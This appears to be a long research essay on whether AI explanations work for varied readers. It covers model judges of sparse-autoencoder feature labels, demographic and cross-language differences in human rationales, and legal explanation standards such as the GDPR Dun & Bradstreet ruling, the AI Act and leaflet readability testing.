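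In a 2024 study, Yan Tao and colleagues tested several OpenAI models up to GPT-4o and found that, by default, the models' values were closest to those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the newer models to answer like a person from a particular country, the match improved for 71% to 81% of countries. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these results may not hold for the ones that now judge labels.

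Values also have little to do with most labels. A person's views on religion or divorce won't affect whether they expect a feature for round shapes to be active in a passage about a crater. The grouping task is closer to the work of a labeller, who looks for what a set of passages has in common. But new passages can show that a label is wrong, because the feature is either active in them or not. If a feature responds to monkeys and bananas because monkeys eat bananas, a label such as "animals and fruit" will lead to wrong predictions about pandas and apples.

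A judge's background should matter more when the words in a label cover different things for different readers. Suppose a feature responds to pancakes and cereal but not to rice porridge, and its label is "breakfast foods". A model judge that applies the label as an American would predicts the feature's activity well and gives the label a high score. A reader in Guangzhou wrongly expects the feature to respond to rice porridge too. With judges from both places, the researchers would probably have found that the label was too broad.

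Researchers could test this with little effort by prompting a model judge to answer as readers from various countries and looking for labels whose scores change. They would then need people from those countries to confirm the differences, since a model's imitation of a reader in Guangzhou may be a stereotype.

### High scores without reading the label

A label can also score well for reasons unrelated to whether anyone understands it. Chen examined tests in which a model judges whether the marked words in a passage fit the label. The tests came from Neuronpedia, a public website that displays features and their labels, and covered 500 features of the small language model GPT-2.

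In active passages, the software that built the tests marked only the words with a fairly strong response, an average of 1.9 words per passage. In inactive passages, it marked a fixed number of words, based on how many words had responded at all in the active ones, for an average of 3.6. Someone who knew about this difference could therefore ignore the label and count the marks. Chen's counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, while the model judges, which had the label, reached 83.8%.

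The rule has an unfair advantage because it requires the number of marks in the inactive passages. But a version without that information reached 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the model judges.

This doesn't mean the model judges were counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of passages had similar marks, the counting rule's score fell to 49.9%, no better than chance, but the score of a Llama model that had served as a judge changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also found no evidence that published rankings of features or autoencoders were wrong. The tests that Jin and colleagues used have no marked words, so this shortcut doesn't apply to them.

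The result still makes scores harder to interpret, because a judge that scores 84% may have understood the label or may have used something else in the test. Heap and colleagues found that labels for random networks score well, which points to a different weakness in the same scores.

Chen's remedy is to give the judge another feature's label and see whether its predictions get worse. In one test, the correlation between predicted and real activity was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with the wrong ones, so that judge was using the labels.

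The same check would work well with people. Researchers could give readers in several countries right and wrong labels for the same features. The drop in accuracy with the wrong labels would show how much the labels themselves help each group.

### Labels meant only for researchers

One might reply that this matters little because feature labels are working notes for interpretability researchers. If only researchers read the labels, no one else needs to understand them. This follows Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim, and Peters and Carman make a similar exception for experts. By this standard, Liu and colleagues chose the right judges, and testing their labels on community health workers would be pointless.

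The reply is sound for a label that helps an engineer decide which of 16,384 features to look at next. Even there, it supports using human researchers as judges, not a model. To show that the labels work for researchers, someone would have to ask researchers to predict from the model's labels where the features are active. None of the text-model papers in the table did this with interpretability researchers.

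Researchers also differ as readers. Of the five papers in the table, two come from universities in China, one from South Korea, one from France and one from the United States. Many people who read English labels for their work learned English as a second language, and they may know more than an American judge about features that respond to other languages.

Knowing how a sparse autoencoder works doesn't give someone the subject knowledge needed to check a label. For example, one of Bouchacourt and Brison's features responds to retinoids, a group of drugs related to vitamin A. An interpretability researcher could easily approve a label that confuses these drugs with other skin treatments, while a dermatologist would notice the mistake at once.

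Finally, anyone can read feature labels on Neuronpedia, and an auditor might cite them as evidence of what a model does. Bouchacourt and Brison want to use theirs to explain to users why a search returned a particular document. They told the language model to use plain words and to write "heart attack" instead of "MI". This makes the labels easier for patients to read, but only clinicians tested them.

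## Whether human rationales and feature labels hold across groups and languages

People who judge feature labels are shown a label to check, but with text classifiers, researchers often collect human judgements before any explanation exists. They ask people to classify a text, for instance as a positive or negative film review, and to mark the words that justify their answer, which are called a human rationale. A method such as LIME then picks out the words that most influenced a model's classification, and the explanation scores well if these match the words people marked.

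Such a score measures plausibility, not faithfulness, and it depends on who did the marking.

### Scoring an explanation against marked words

Suppose two annotators read "We waited an hour, but the soup was wonderful and we will be back." Both call it positive. Ana marks "soup" and "wonderful", while Ben marks "wonderful", "will", "be" and "back". The usual measure of overlap is token F1:

token F1 = 2 × number of shared words ÷ (number of words in one selection + number in the other)

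Ana and Ben share one word, so their token F1 is 2 × 1 ÷ (2 + 4), or 0.33, although they agree on the answer. Suppose method X highlights "hour", "soup" and "wonderful", and method Y highlights "wonderful", "be" and "back".

| | Scored against Ana | Scored against Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Method Y | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Method X ranks above method Y if Ana is the judge, but below it if Ben is. This interaction between method and judge requires only that Ana and Ben like different things about a restaurant.

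Researchers usually merge several rationales into one by majority vote, which hides such disagreement. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a collection of English posts in which three people had marked the words that made a post hateful or offensive. Their agreement on the words was 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A majority vote discards every word that only one of the three marked. Muscato and colleagues also try weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it, which preserves the disagreement but doesn't record who disagreed.

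Token F1 also counts agreement that arises by chance. Two people who each mark 30% of the words at random will score about 0.30, and two who each mark half will score about 0.50. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) therefore prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance.

### Six groups of annotators

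Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected rationales from Black, Latino and white people on Prolific, and split each group into people under 36 and people over 37. Earlier researchers had typically told annotators the correct answer and asked them to justify it. Jakobsen and colleagues let people choose their own answer because explaining someone else's choice is error-prone. Their analysis covers 744 people who judged about ten texts each. Every text had one answer and one rationale from each of the six groups.

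| Texts | Number | All six groups gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 480 | 209 (44%) |
| Film reviews | 263 | 152 (58%) |
| Common-sense questions | 500 | 161 (32%) |

These percentages could arise even if the groups didn't differ. If every participant independently gave the most common answer 87% of the time, six participants would all give it only 43% of the time.

To compare rationales fairly, the researchers used only the 522 texts on which all six groups agreed. White participants' rationales overlapped most with other people's, and young Black participants' overlapped least, especially on the reviews. Overlap was lowest for the common-sense questions, where the same answer can have several justifications. For example, people who all choose "bus depot" as the place to find a line of people outside might mark "people standing" or "a line outside" as their reason.

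The study can't show how much of this comes from group membership. Each group supplied only one rationale per text, so it is unknown how much two young Black participants would have differed on the same text. Each group had only 26 members for the film reviews, so a few people who marked unusually many or few words could have shifted its average. Ethnicity was also hard to establish. Many people registered on Prolific as Latino described themselves as white in the study's own questionnaire, and the researchers replaced them.

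One study compared people's rationales with the words that most influenced 16 older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa. On reviews, the models matched older participants' rationales better than younger participants' in each ethnic group, except among white participants judging film reviews. On common-sense questions, the groups hardly differed. A model that agreed with a group's answers did not necessarily match that group's rationales.

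But the models' rationales did not match any group's well. With one of the two explanation methods, their average token F1 was 0.29. Random marking would have scored nearly as high, because people marked about 30% of the words and the researchers set the models to mark the same share as each group. The average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054, which chance alone could produce if one group marked 28% of the words and another 33%. The finding that the models' rationales are closer to older people's therefore needs to be retested with a measure that corrects for chance.

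The ranking of the models was more stable than their scores. A small model called DistilRoBERTa matched the rationales of all six groups best on both kinds of review, so anyone using those rationales to choose a model would have picked the same one whichever group served as judges.

### What newer models add

The 16 models are now mainly of historical interest, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison between groups with current models, although the data are available. The current version of Brandl and Eberle's paper uses the same film reviews to test newer models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, by asking each model to quote the words behind its answer. Agreement with the human rationales, measured by kappa, was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 in English, well above chance. But Brandl and Eberle averaged the rationales of everyone who had chosen the right answer and applied a threshold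 of one half. This would drop a word that only the young Black and young Latino participants marked, so the results can't show which groups the models match.

Other researchers have compared models with demographic groups, but only on their answers. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) covers three models and four datasets, and reports that demographics were not the main influence on agreement. The models did worst on texts that people disagreed about. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports a more systematic pattern across three datasets, with models furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. Neither result can be extended to reasons, because agreement on answers was a poor guide to agreement on reasons in the one study that measured both.

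### Rationales in several languages

In *Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?*, Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues (2022) translated 250 sentences from English film reviews into Danish and Italian, corrected the translations by hand, and had native speakers mark rationales. They compared the rationales with LIME and SHAP explanations of two multilingual models.

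The table shows two kinds of agreement, averaged over the models. "Which words" is the chance, in percent, that the method gives a marked word more weight than an unmarked one, so guessing would score 50. "Order" compares the method's top words with the ones people ranked as most important, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (identical lists).

| | English | Italian | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
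| Which words, SHAP | 68.9 | 69.2 | 67.4 |
| Which words, LIME | 66.2 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Order, SHAP | 50.9 | 49.0 | 48.5 |
| Order, LIME | 52.0 | 51.7 | 49.6 |

Danish has the lowest score in every row, which is a population difference. In all three languages, SHAP is better at finding the marked words and LIME is better at ordering them, so the ranking of the two methods depends on the measure but not on the language. This is encouraging, though the three languages are related and only four people did the marking. Each language had two annotators, so some of the four must have worked in more than one language.

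Hindi and Telugu are a harder test. In *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers marked the hateful words in social media posts, and the researchers asked three language models to do the same. The scores are token F1.

| | Telugu | Hindi | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Llama comes first in Telugu and Hindi, but GPT-4o comes first in English. This reversal seems to make English results a bad guide for other languages. A plausible reason for it appears in one Hindi post, which tells critics that "dogs are allowed to bark". People marked "dogs", the word for barking and an idiom for taking offense, while the models marked only "dogs".

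However, the posts differ in more than language. The Telugu comments average 6.5 words and the Hindi and English posts about 19, but people marked roughly three words per post in all three languages. When three words are marked, a model that marks every word scores 0.67 on a six-word comment, which is higher than any method's average in Telugu, but only 0.27 on a 19-word post. Llama may have come first in Telugu partly because it marked more words. The Telugu text had also been automatically converted from Latin script, which Rehman and colleagues blame for some of the models' poor results. To attribute the reversal to language, they would need translations of the same posts, as in the Danish and Italian study.

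They also retrained their annotators and had them mark the posts again until agreement was high. This makes the data more consistent, but it can remove real differences between readers, such as when only one of three people recognizes a regional insult.

### When the explanation is in English

An English-speaking auditor may ask for an English explanation of a decision about a Hindi text. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests how using English affects the explanation. Two models classified texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, quoted the supporting words in the original language, and explained their answers in either that language or English.

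To test faithfulness, the researchers hid the quoted words and checked whether the model's answer changed. In all 24 combinations of model, task and language, the answer changed less often when the explanation was in English. The largest drop was for Hindi fact-checking with Qwen2.5, from 58% of cases to 10%. The models' accuracy barely changed, so poorer comprehension of the texts does not explain the drops.

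Overlap with human rationales nevertheless rose in 16 of the 24 combinations. In one Hindi example, a model was asked whether a woman used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation quoted the text about both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding that text changed its answer, whereas its English explanation quoted only the text about the rain, and hiding it did not change the answer.

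The human rationales in this study came from English datasets, and the researchers translated them for two of the three tasks. A higher score therefore means a closer match with what annotators of the English text considered important. Bilingual raters tended to find explanations more convincing when they overlapped more with the rationales (a correlation of 0.67), but the researchers did not ask native speakers to mark the Hindi or Bengali texts. These speakers might have marked different words, particularly in hate speech, where overlap with the translated rationales fell as often as it rose.

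### English labels for features that respond to other languages

Some features, such as those for smallness and oppositeness in Claude, respond to the same idea in several languages. Their labels are still in English, and if the passages used to write a label are mostly English too, the label may describe only what the feature does in English.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting one into the other changes the letters but not the words. He took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and selected features of the model Gemma 3 that were active for both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version. He kept those whose labels on Neuronpedia described a topic, such as "political leaders". If a label holds across languages and alphabets,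 its feature should also be active for the other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often the feature was inactive for those versions, at an early and a late layer of the model.

| Version of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian, original wording | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 34.6% |

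A feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in the Latin alphabet, but not when the same sentence was written in Cyrillic.

The selection favors English and Russian, because Karne chose only features that had already responded to the sentence in those languages. He therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper limits. The gap between the two Serbian alphabets is better evidence, since he used neither to select features. He suggests that the model saw less Serbian in Cyrillic during training. But he recorded only the features active at the end of each sentence, so the athlete feature may have responded to the word for "skier" and then switched off. A related feature may also have taken over.

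In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025), toxic-language classifiers built on a model's features worked best when trained in the language they were tested on, and moderately worse when trained on English and tested on another language.

No published study seems to have asked native speakers to judge the labels of features that respond to their language. Karne recruited two native speakers each for English, Russian and Serbian, but they checked the reworded sentences, not the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) covers 540 language-specific features from data in 15 languages. Language models wrote and scored all the labels for about $50. That low price helps explain why researchers skip native speakers, but a model that misreads an idiom when writing a label may misread it again when scoring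 it.

### Wrong labels, untranslatable labels and unreadable evidence

A bad result for a label in another language can have three causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

The label may be wrong even in English. For example, a feature labeled "political leaders" may respond to any person's title, and ordinary tests on new English passages can reveal this.

A label may also be accurate but not translate exactly. Russian has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so the label "blue things" has no exact Russian equivalent. A reader given the word for dark blue will wrongly expect the feature not to respond to a summer sky, even if the feature responds to blue equally well in both languages. In Karne's examples, by contrast, the feature covers the concept in one language but not fully in another, and a more accurate label would state that limit.

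Finally, the judge may be unable to read the evidence. A researcher who doesn't know Telugu can't tell whether a label fits a set of Telugu passages, and a machine translation may drop the insult the feature responds to. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) deals with SHAP and LIME charts that even native speakers can't read because they display right-to-left languages such as Urdu incorrectly. Its software draws the chart correctly and can add a written explanation in Urdu, with an English version for reviewers. The explanation describes how the surrounding words make a term offensive, which goes beyond the SHAP values, so an English-speaking reviewer could mistake the software's interpretation for the model's reasons.

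Bilingual judges could separate these causes, much as bilingual students helped psychologists separate language from culture. They would read a label in English or Serbian and predict whether the feature is active in passages in each language. If their predictions were poor in both languages with either version of the label, the label would be wrong. If, with either version, they predicted well for English passages but poorly for Serbian ones, the label would be broader than the feature. If only the Serbian label led to poor predictions, the label would have been translated badly. Researchers who don't know Serbian could do the same task with machine translations of the passages. If they were less accurate than the bilingual judges, the difference would show how much of the evidence they had been unable to read.

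## The reader assumed by legal rights to an explanation

Researchers can choose which readers a feature label has to work for, but companies that make automated decisions about people have less choice, because several laws entitle those people to an explanation and set a standard for how clear it must be. These laws differ considerably in the reader they assume, and they rarely require anyone to test an explanation on such readers.

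### A ten-euro phone contract

The main European ruling on what such an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It concerns a woman in Austria whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy.

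CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

The agency had sent CK a score and said it had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". The information suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the phone operator had refused her for poor credit.

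An invented example shows how little "equal weighting" explains. Suppose the agency gives each person a value from 0 to 100 for date of birth, address and sex, averages the three, and approves anyone with an average of at least 50. CK gets 40, 20 and 60, so her average is 40. If the agency tells her only that all three counted equally, that is true, but she can't tell that her address lowered her average the most or that a value of 50 for it would have got her approved.

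In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had complied, although it had told CK nothing more. CK challenged this decision, and a Viennese court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

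This list would suit another expert very well. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice whether CK was entitled to it.

### Why neither a formula nor every step is enough

The Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and do so in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

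A company can't meet its duty to explain by "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" or by "the detailed description of all the steps", because the Court found that neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court also ruled out complexity as an excuse, so a company that chooses a model with millions of parameters still owes an explanation.

The Court based these requirements on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. An explanation that CK finds pleasant to read but can't use to challenge the refusal would therefore fail its purpose. In user-study terms, the Court's reasoning suggests that measured understanding matters more than perceived understanding.

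The Court suggested, as an example, that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues provides modest support for giving a range of values instead of a single one, but nearly all its participants were graduates, and they were estimating prices rather than contesting a refusal.

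An explanation in plain language can still be false. The agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, which she could easily understand, but this didn't match the assessment behind the refusal. The Court therefore required the agency to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the one it had actually produced.

The expert's formula would still be useful to a data protection authority or court checking such claims. Authorities can demand all the information they need for an investigation. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the disputed material to the authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The explanation must therefore be one that CK can understand, but she doesn't have to be the one who checks whether it is faithful.

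The word "meaningful" has different senses in different language versions of the GDPR. The Court of Justice noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions use words that stress importance. The English and German words can mean either that information is easy to understand or that it has some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so companies have to satisfy all of them.

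### The average member of the intended audience

The judgment refers to "the data subject", the person whose data a company uses. It doesn't specify how well that person reads or what she knows about credit scores. The most detailed official description of the reader is in *Guidelines on transparency under Regulation 2016/679* (2017, revised 2018), by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities. The Working Party interpreted "intelligible" to mean that "an average member of the intended audience" should understand the information.

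This standard depends on the audience. A company that collects data about working professionals can assume a higher level of understanding than one that collects data about children. A company should also account for users it knows have disabilities or difficulty accessing information.

The Working Party expects companies to know their audience already. According to IAPP's *What's new in WP29's final guidelines on transparency*, the final guidelines seem to simplify what the draft expected of companies on this point. A company that is unsure whether people will understand a text "can" test it on user panels or consult consumer groups. It "may wish" to try out different formats before publishing. The guidelines don't make testing compulsory, but a record of such tests is useful evidence because the GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they are transparent.

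They are a little stricter about language. A company that targets speakers of another language should provide a translation they can understand without having to decipher it. This helps a Turkish speaker in Vienna if the company advertises in Turkish, but not necessarily if it only has some customers who speak Turkish.

If half of an audience reads worse than its "average" member, almost half of its readers could fail to understand a text that only just suits that member. The result also depends on how a company defines the audience. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a phone contract and the company refuses 100 of them. Assume that 95% of people who read well understand its explanation, but only 50% of people who read poorly do.

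| Audience | Read well | Read poorly | Understand the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 900 | 100 | 905 of 1,000 (90.5%) |
| Refused applicants | 60 | 40 | 77 of 100 (77%) |

These numbers are invented, but people who are refused credit may well differ from other applicants, for instance because more of them have recently moved to the country. An explanation of a refusal is meant for the people refused, so it makes more sense to test it on them. A company that tests it on its customers in general could greatly overestimate how well refused applicants understand it.

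### Two readers in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides the task of explaining between an AI system's developer and its deployer, the organization that uses it, such as a bank that buys software for scoring loan applications. Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to give them instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear".

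*Article 86* of the Act addresses the people the decisions affect. If a bank relies on a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan, and the applicant believes this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the bank of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right also covers decisions in which a person took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machine.

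A bank can explain a decision to a loan applicant only as well as it understands the system. Developers may write for readers like themselves, as they did when they used terms like "confusion matrix" in explanations meant for medical staff. Bank employees who receive such a text have to guess what it means before they can put it into plain words for the applicant. Explanations in a hospital might also have two audiences, physicians and patients, who can prefer different kinds of explanation.

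Both articles were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed many of the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

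The Omnibus did not change Article 86 or move the part of the Act that contains it, so under the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, it keeps the general date of August 2, 2026. On a literal reading, loan applicants already have a right to an explanation, but the developer doesn't yet have to give the bank the information it needs to provide one.

In practice the right may be weaker than this suggests. It covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before the new date unless their design changes significantly afterward. A bank could argue that its existing software is exempt until such a change. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list was not postponed. Until a court settles the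 question, the GDPR is a safer basis for a claim like CK's.

### Credit refusals in the United States and high-impact AI in South Korea

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The statement of reasons must "be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, so a letter like the one CK received would probably be insufficient.

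Written notices must also be "clear and conspicuous", which the official commentary interprets as a reasonably understandable format that doesn't obscure the required information. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

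The rule therefore assumes a reader who can work out the direction alone. Most people could probably do this for length of residence. It is harder for "number of recent inquiries", another reason on the official sample form. Someone who grew up with American credit reports may know that applying for several credit cards in a short time can count against them, while a recent immigrant may not know what an inquiry is. Regulation B allows lenders to send notices in other languages if they provide an English version on request, but it doesn't require them to translate anything.

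South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, uses almost the same words as the European Article 86. Under its basic principles, affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's final result. A separate article requires companies that offer high-impact AI, which includes loan screening, to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining results.

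But the Korean Act limits both duties to what is technically possible, and the first also to what is reasonable. A company might argue that its model is too complex to explain clearly, an excuse the Court of Justice rejected for the GDPR. The assumed reader is the affected person, as in Europe, but that person may get less of an explanation if the system is complex.

A judge in Vienna, Seoul or Chicago deciding whether an explanation is clear enough will find no figure in these rules for how many readers must understand it.

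### Medicine leaflets, which companies must try out on patients

EU law is much more demanding about the leaflets that come with medicines. A company must consult the kinds of patients who will use the medicine and take the results into account, so that the leaflet is "legible, clear and easy to use". The European Commission's 2009 readability guideline, which Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM (2025), has republished, describes how companies can meet this duty. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, still refers companies to the guideline in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

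The law doesn't prescribe one method, but the guideline gives a detailed example. The company first tries its questions on three to six people. It then interviews groups of 10, revising the leaflet until one group does well enough, and tests that version on 10 more people. Each person answers about 12 to 15 questions in no more than 45 minutes. They must find the relevant passage, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do, for instance after missing a dose. *User test*, a presentation by Sherwood, an assessor at Sweden's medicines agency, summarizes the task as "find, understand, act".

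To pass, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline translates into 16 of 20 people for each question. A good result on one question can't make up for a bad result on another. The British guidance *User Testing Policy on Patient Information Leaflets for Parallel Importers* has the same rule.

Participants should resemble the patients who will take the medicine, and companies should exclude doctors, nurses and pharmacists. AKPPM's text also encourages companies to include people who find written information difficult or don't use documents at work, because information that the least able readers can use will benefit everyone. But it doesn't say how many of the 20 participants should come from these groups.

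A company normally has to test a patient leaflet in only one language for the whole European Economic Area. It must then review the translations thoroughly and avoid literal renderings that sound unnatural. If it tests the leaflet in English, it doesn't have to check whether patients in Finland can answer the same questions from the Finnish version. Translators can catch awkward phrases, but because they understand the original, they may not notice what confuses someone who has seen only the translation.

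In the United States, companies sometimes have to test the labels of nonprescription medicines for comprehension. The Food and Drug Administration's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives recommendations for these tests. The underlying regulation requires wording that "the ordinary individual, including individuals of low comprehension" is likely to understand. Unlike the European data protection standard, it explicitly includes people with below-average comprehension.

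The FDA recommends that the share of participants with low literacy match the share of American adults with only basic reading skills, and that there be enough of them to analyze separately. It also recommends that companies measure literacy with a validated test, because education is "not a reliable substitute". The same caution applies to user studies of AI explanations, which often report participants' degrees but not how well they read.

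The recommended questions require people to apply the label to a new case, such as how many teaspoons to give a boy of 8 who weighs 52 pounds, or whether a pregnant woman may take the drug. The pregnancy question has a follow-up because a person who guesses has a 50% chance of being right. These tasks closely resemble forward simulation. A company could easily adapt them to credit decisions by describing an applicant and asking people whether the system would approve her.

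The FDA's minimum standard for taking part is the ability to read and understand English. People who can't may be excluded, although they can buy the same medicine.

### How a leaflet can pass and still fail a minority

The European pass mark allows four wrong answers to each question, and AKPPM's text states that the 16 right answers need not come from the same 16 people. Suppose there are 15 questions and four of the 20 participants get each one wrong. The leaflet passes however those errors are distributed. If the same four people fail every time, 16 people understand the whole leaflet and four understand none of it. If the errors are spread evenly, each person gets three questions wrong and nobody understands the whole leaflet.

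In the first case, four of the twenty readers have learned nothing from the leaflet. If they are the only participants who read poorly, the leaflet has failed every such reader in the test, but the score for each question is still 80%.

The sample may also miss a minority entirely. If 5% of patients have trouble with the leaflet because of their language or schooling, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 36% of the time.

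With only 20 people, the results are also imprecise. A score of 16 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. If just 70% of patients would understand a warning, that warning still has a 24% chance of reaching the pass mark. A leaflet that is unclear throughout will almost certainly fail, because every question has to pass, but a single unclear warning could pass.

The FDA guards against this by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be above a target the company sets in advance. If the target were 80%, all 20 participants in a European-sized test would have to answer correctly. In a test with 300 people, 254 correct answers would be enough.

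But a larger sample doesn't solve the problem of the average. In the following invented result, a fifth of the 300 participants have low literacy.

| Participants | Number | Answered correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher literacy | 240 | 221 | 92% |
| Low literacy | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| All | 300 | 257 | 86% |

The confidence interval for the whole sample starts at about 81%, so the label meets the 80% target. Yet 40% of the 60 people with low literacy gave a wrong answer, and the group is large enough for the company to be fairly sure that this is more than bad luck. Analyzing them separately, as the FDA recommends, would reveal the problem, but the guidance doesn't set a separate pass mark for them. The company and the regulator still have to decide whether 60% correct is acceptable, which should depend on how dangerous the misunderstanding is.

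### An average reader or the people affected

The law is more predictable when it assumes a fixed average reader. A company can write one text, check it against known rules for plain language and publish it without waiting for a study. A judge can read the same text and decide whether an ordinary adult would understand it. If the law required every recipient to understand, no company could know in advance whether it had complied, since someone will misunderstand almost any text.

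Testing also costs money, though perhaps less than companies would claim. Twenty 45-minute interviews take 15 hours, plus time for recruitment, analysis and revisions. A national credit agency could easily afford this. It would be harder for a small employer that uses purchased software to sort a few dozen job applications a year, so it would make more sense for the software company to do the test once for all its customers.

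AI explanations are harder to test than medicine leaflets. Every patient who takes a medicine gets the same leaflet, but two people a bank turns down may get different explanations, and both explanations may change when the bank updates its model. The bank can't test each explanation before sending it, but it can test its template with a range of typical and unusual cases. Medicine regulators sometimes accept a similar shortcut, letting a company rely on earlier tests of comparable leaflets.

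The main argument against a fixed reader is that writers are bad at imagining one. The jaundice app's designers took advice from local staff, but the health workers in Uttar Pradesh misread the highlights anyway. A reviewer who checked the app against an imagined average health worker would probably have missed the problem too.

People also tend to imagine a reader who resembles themselves. A lawyer in Vienna may think anyone can understand a sentence about "the weighting of sociodemographic factors". Testing the sentence on ten people whom the phone operator has refused would show, in an afternoon or two, whether they understand it.

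For decisions with serious consequences, testing explanations on the people affected seems worth the cost, at least for a company that makes thousands of them. The average reader can remain the standard for drafting and for minor matters. But if a law required tests, it should also require separate results for people who read poorly or use another language, because otherwise companies could choose a sample that passes.

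Some people will not understand even a well-tested text. The directive on medicines allows for this by requiring leaflets that let people act appropriately "when necessary with the help of health professionals". The GDPR offers comparable help in many cases by letting people demand that a human get involved in an automated decision. The human reviewer could answer their questions if the reviewer understands the system.

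### What a user study can prove about compliance

A user study can provide good evidence that an explanation is intelligible if it tests whether people can do what the law is meant to enable them to do. For a case like CK's, researchers could recruit people whom lenders have recently refused and give them the file of a fictional applicant with an outdated address. One group would get the refusal and the explanation, and the other only the refusal. Both groups would then say which data had affected the decision, whether the applicant's current address would have changed the result, and what the applicant should contest.

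The second group matters because people already have ideas about credit. If 75% of people with the explanation spot the outdated address, but 70% of people without it do too, the explanation has helped very little. The FDA's label studies have no such comparison group, but this matters less there because few people can guess the right dose of an unfamiliar medicine.

Satisfaction ratings would be much weaker evidence. In the Rajasthan study of health chatbots, community health workers followed wrong advice most often when it came from the version they liked best. An applicant who is satisfied with an explanation may even be less likely to question a decision that should be questioned.

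Even the best result on a comprehension test doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the law. Courts interpret "intelligible", and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act sets a percentage for it. A score of 85% among native German speakers also doesn't show whether applicants who get a Turkish translation understand it. A bad result is more conclusive, because a company will find it hard to argue that its explanation is intelligible to its audience if most of the people it refuses can't name a single reason for the refusal after reading it.

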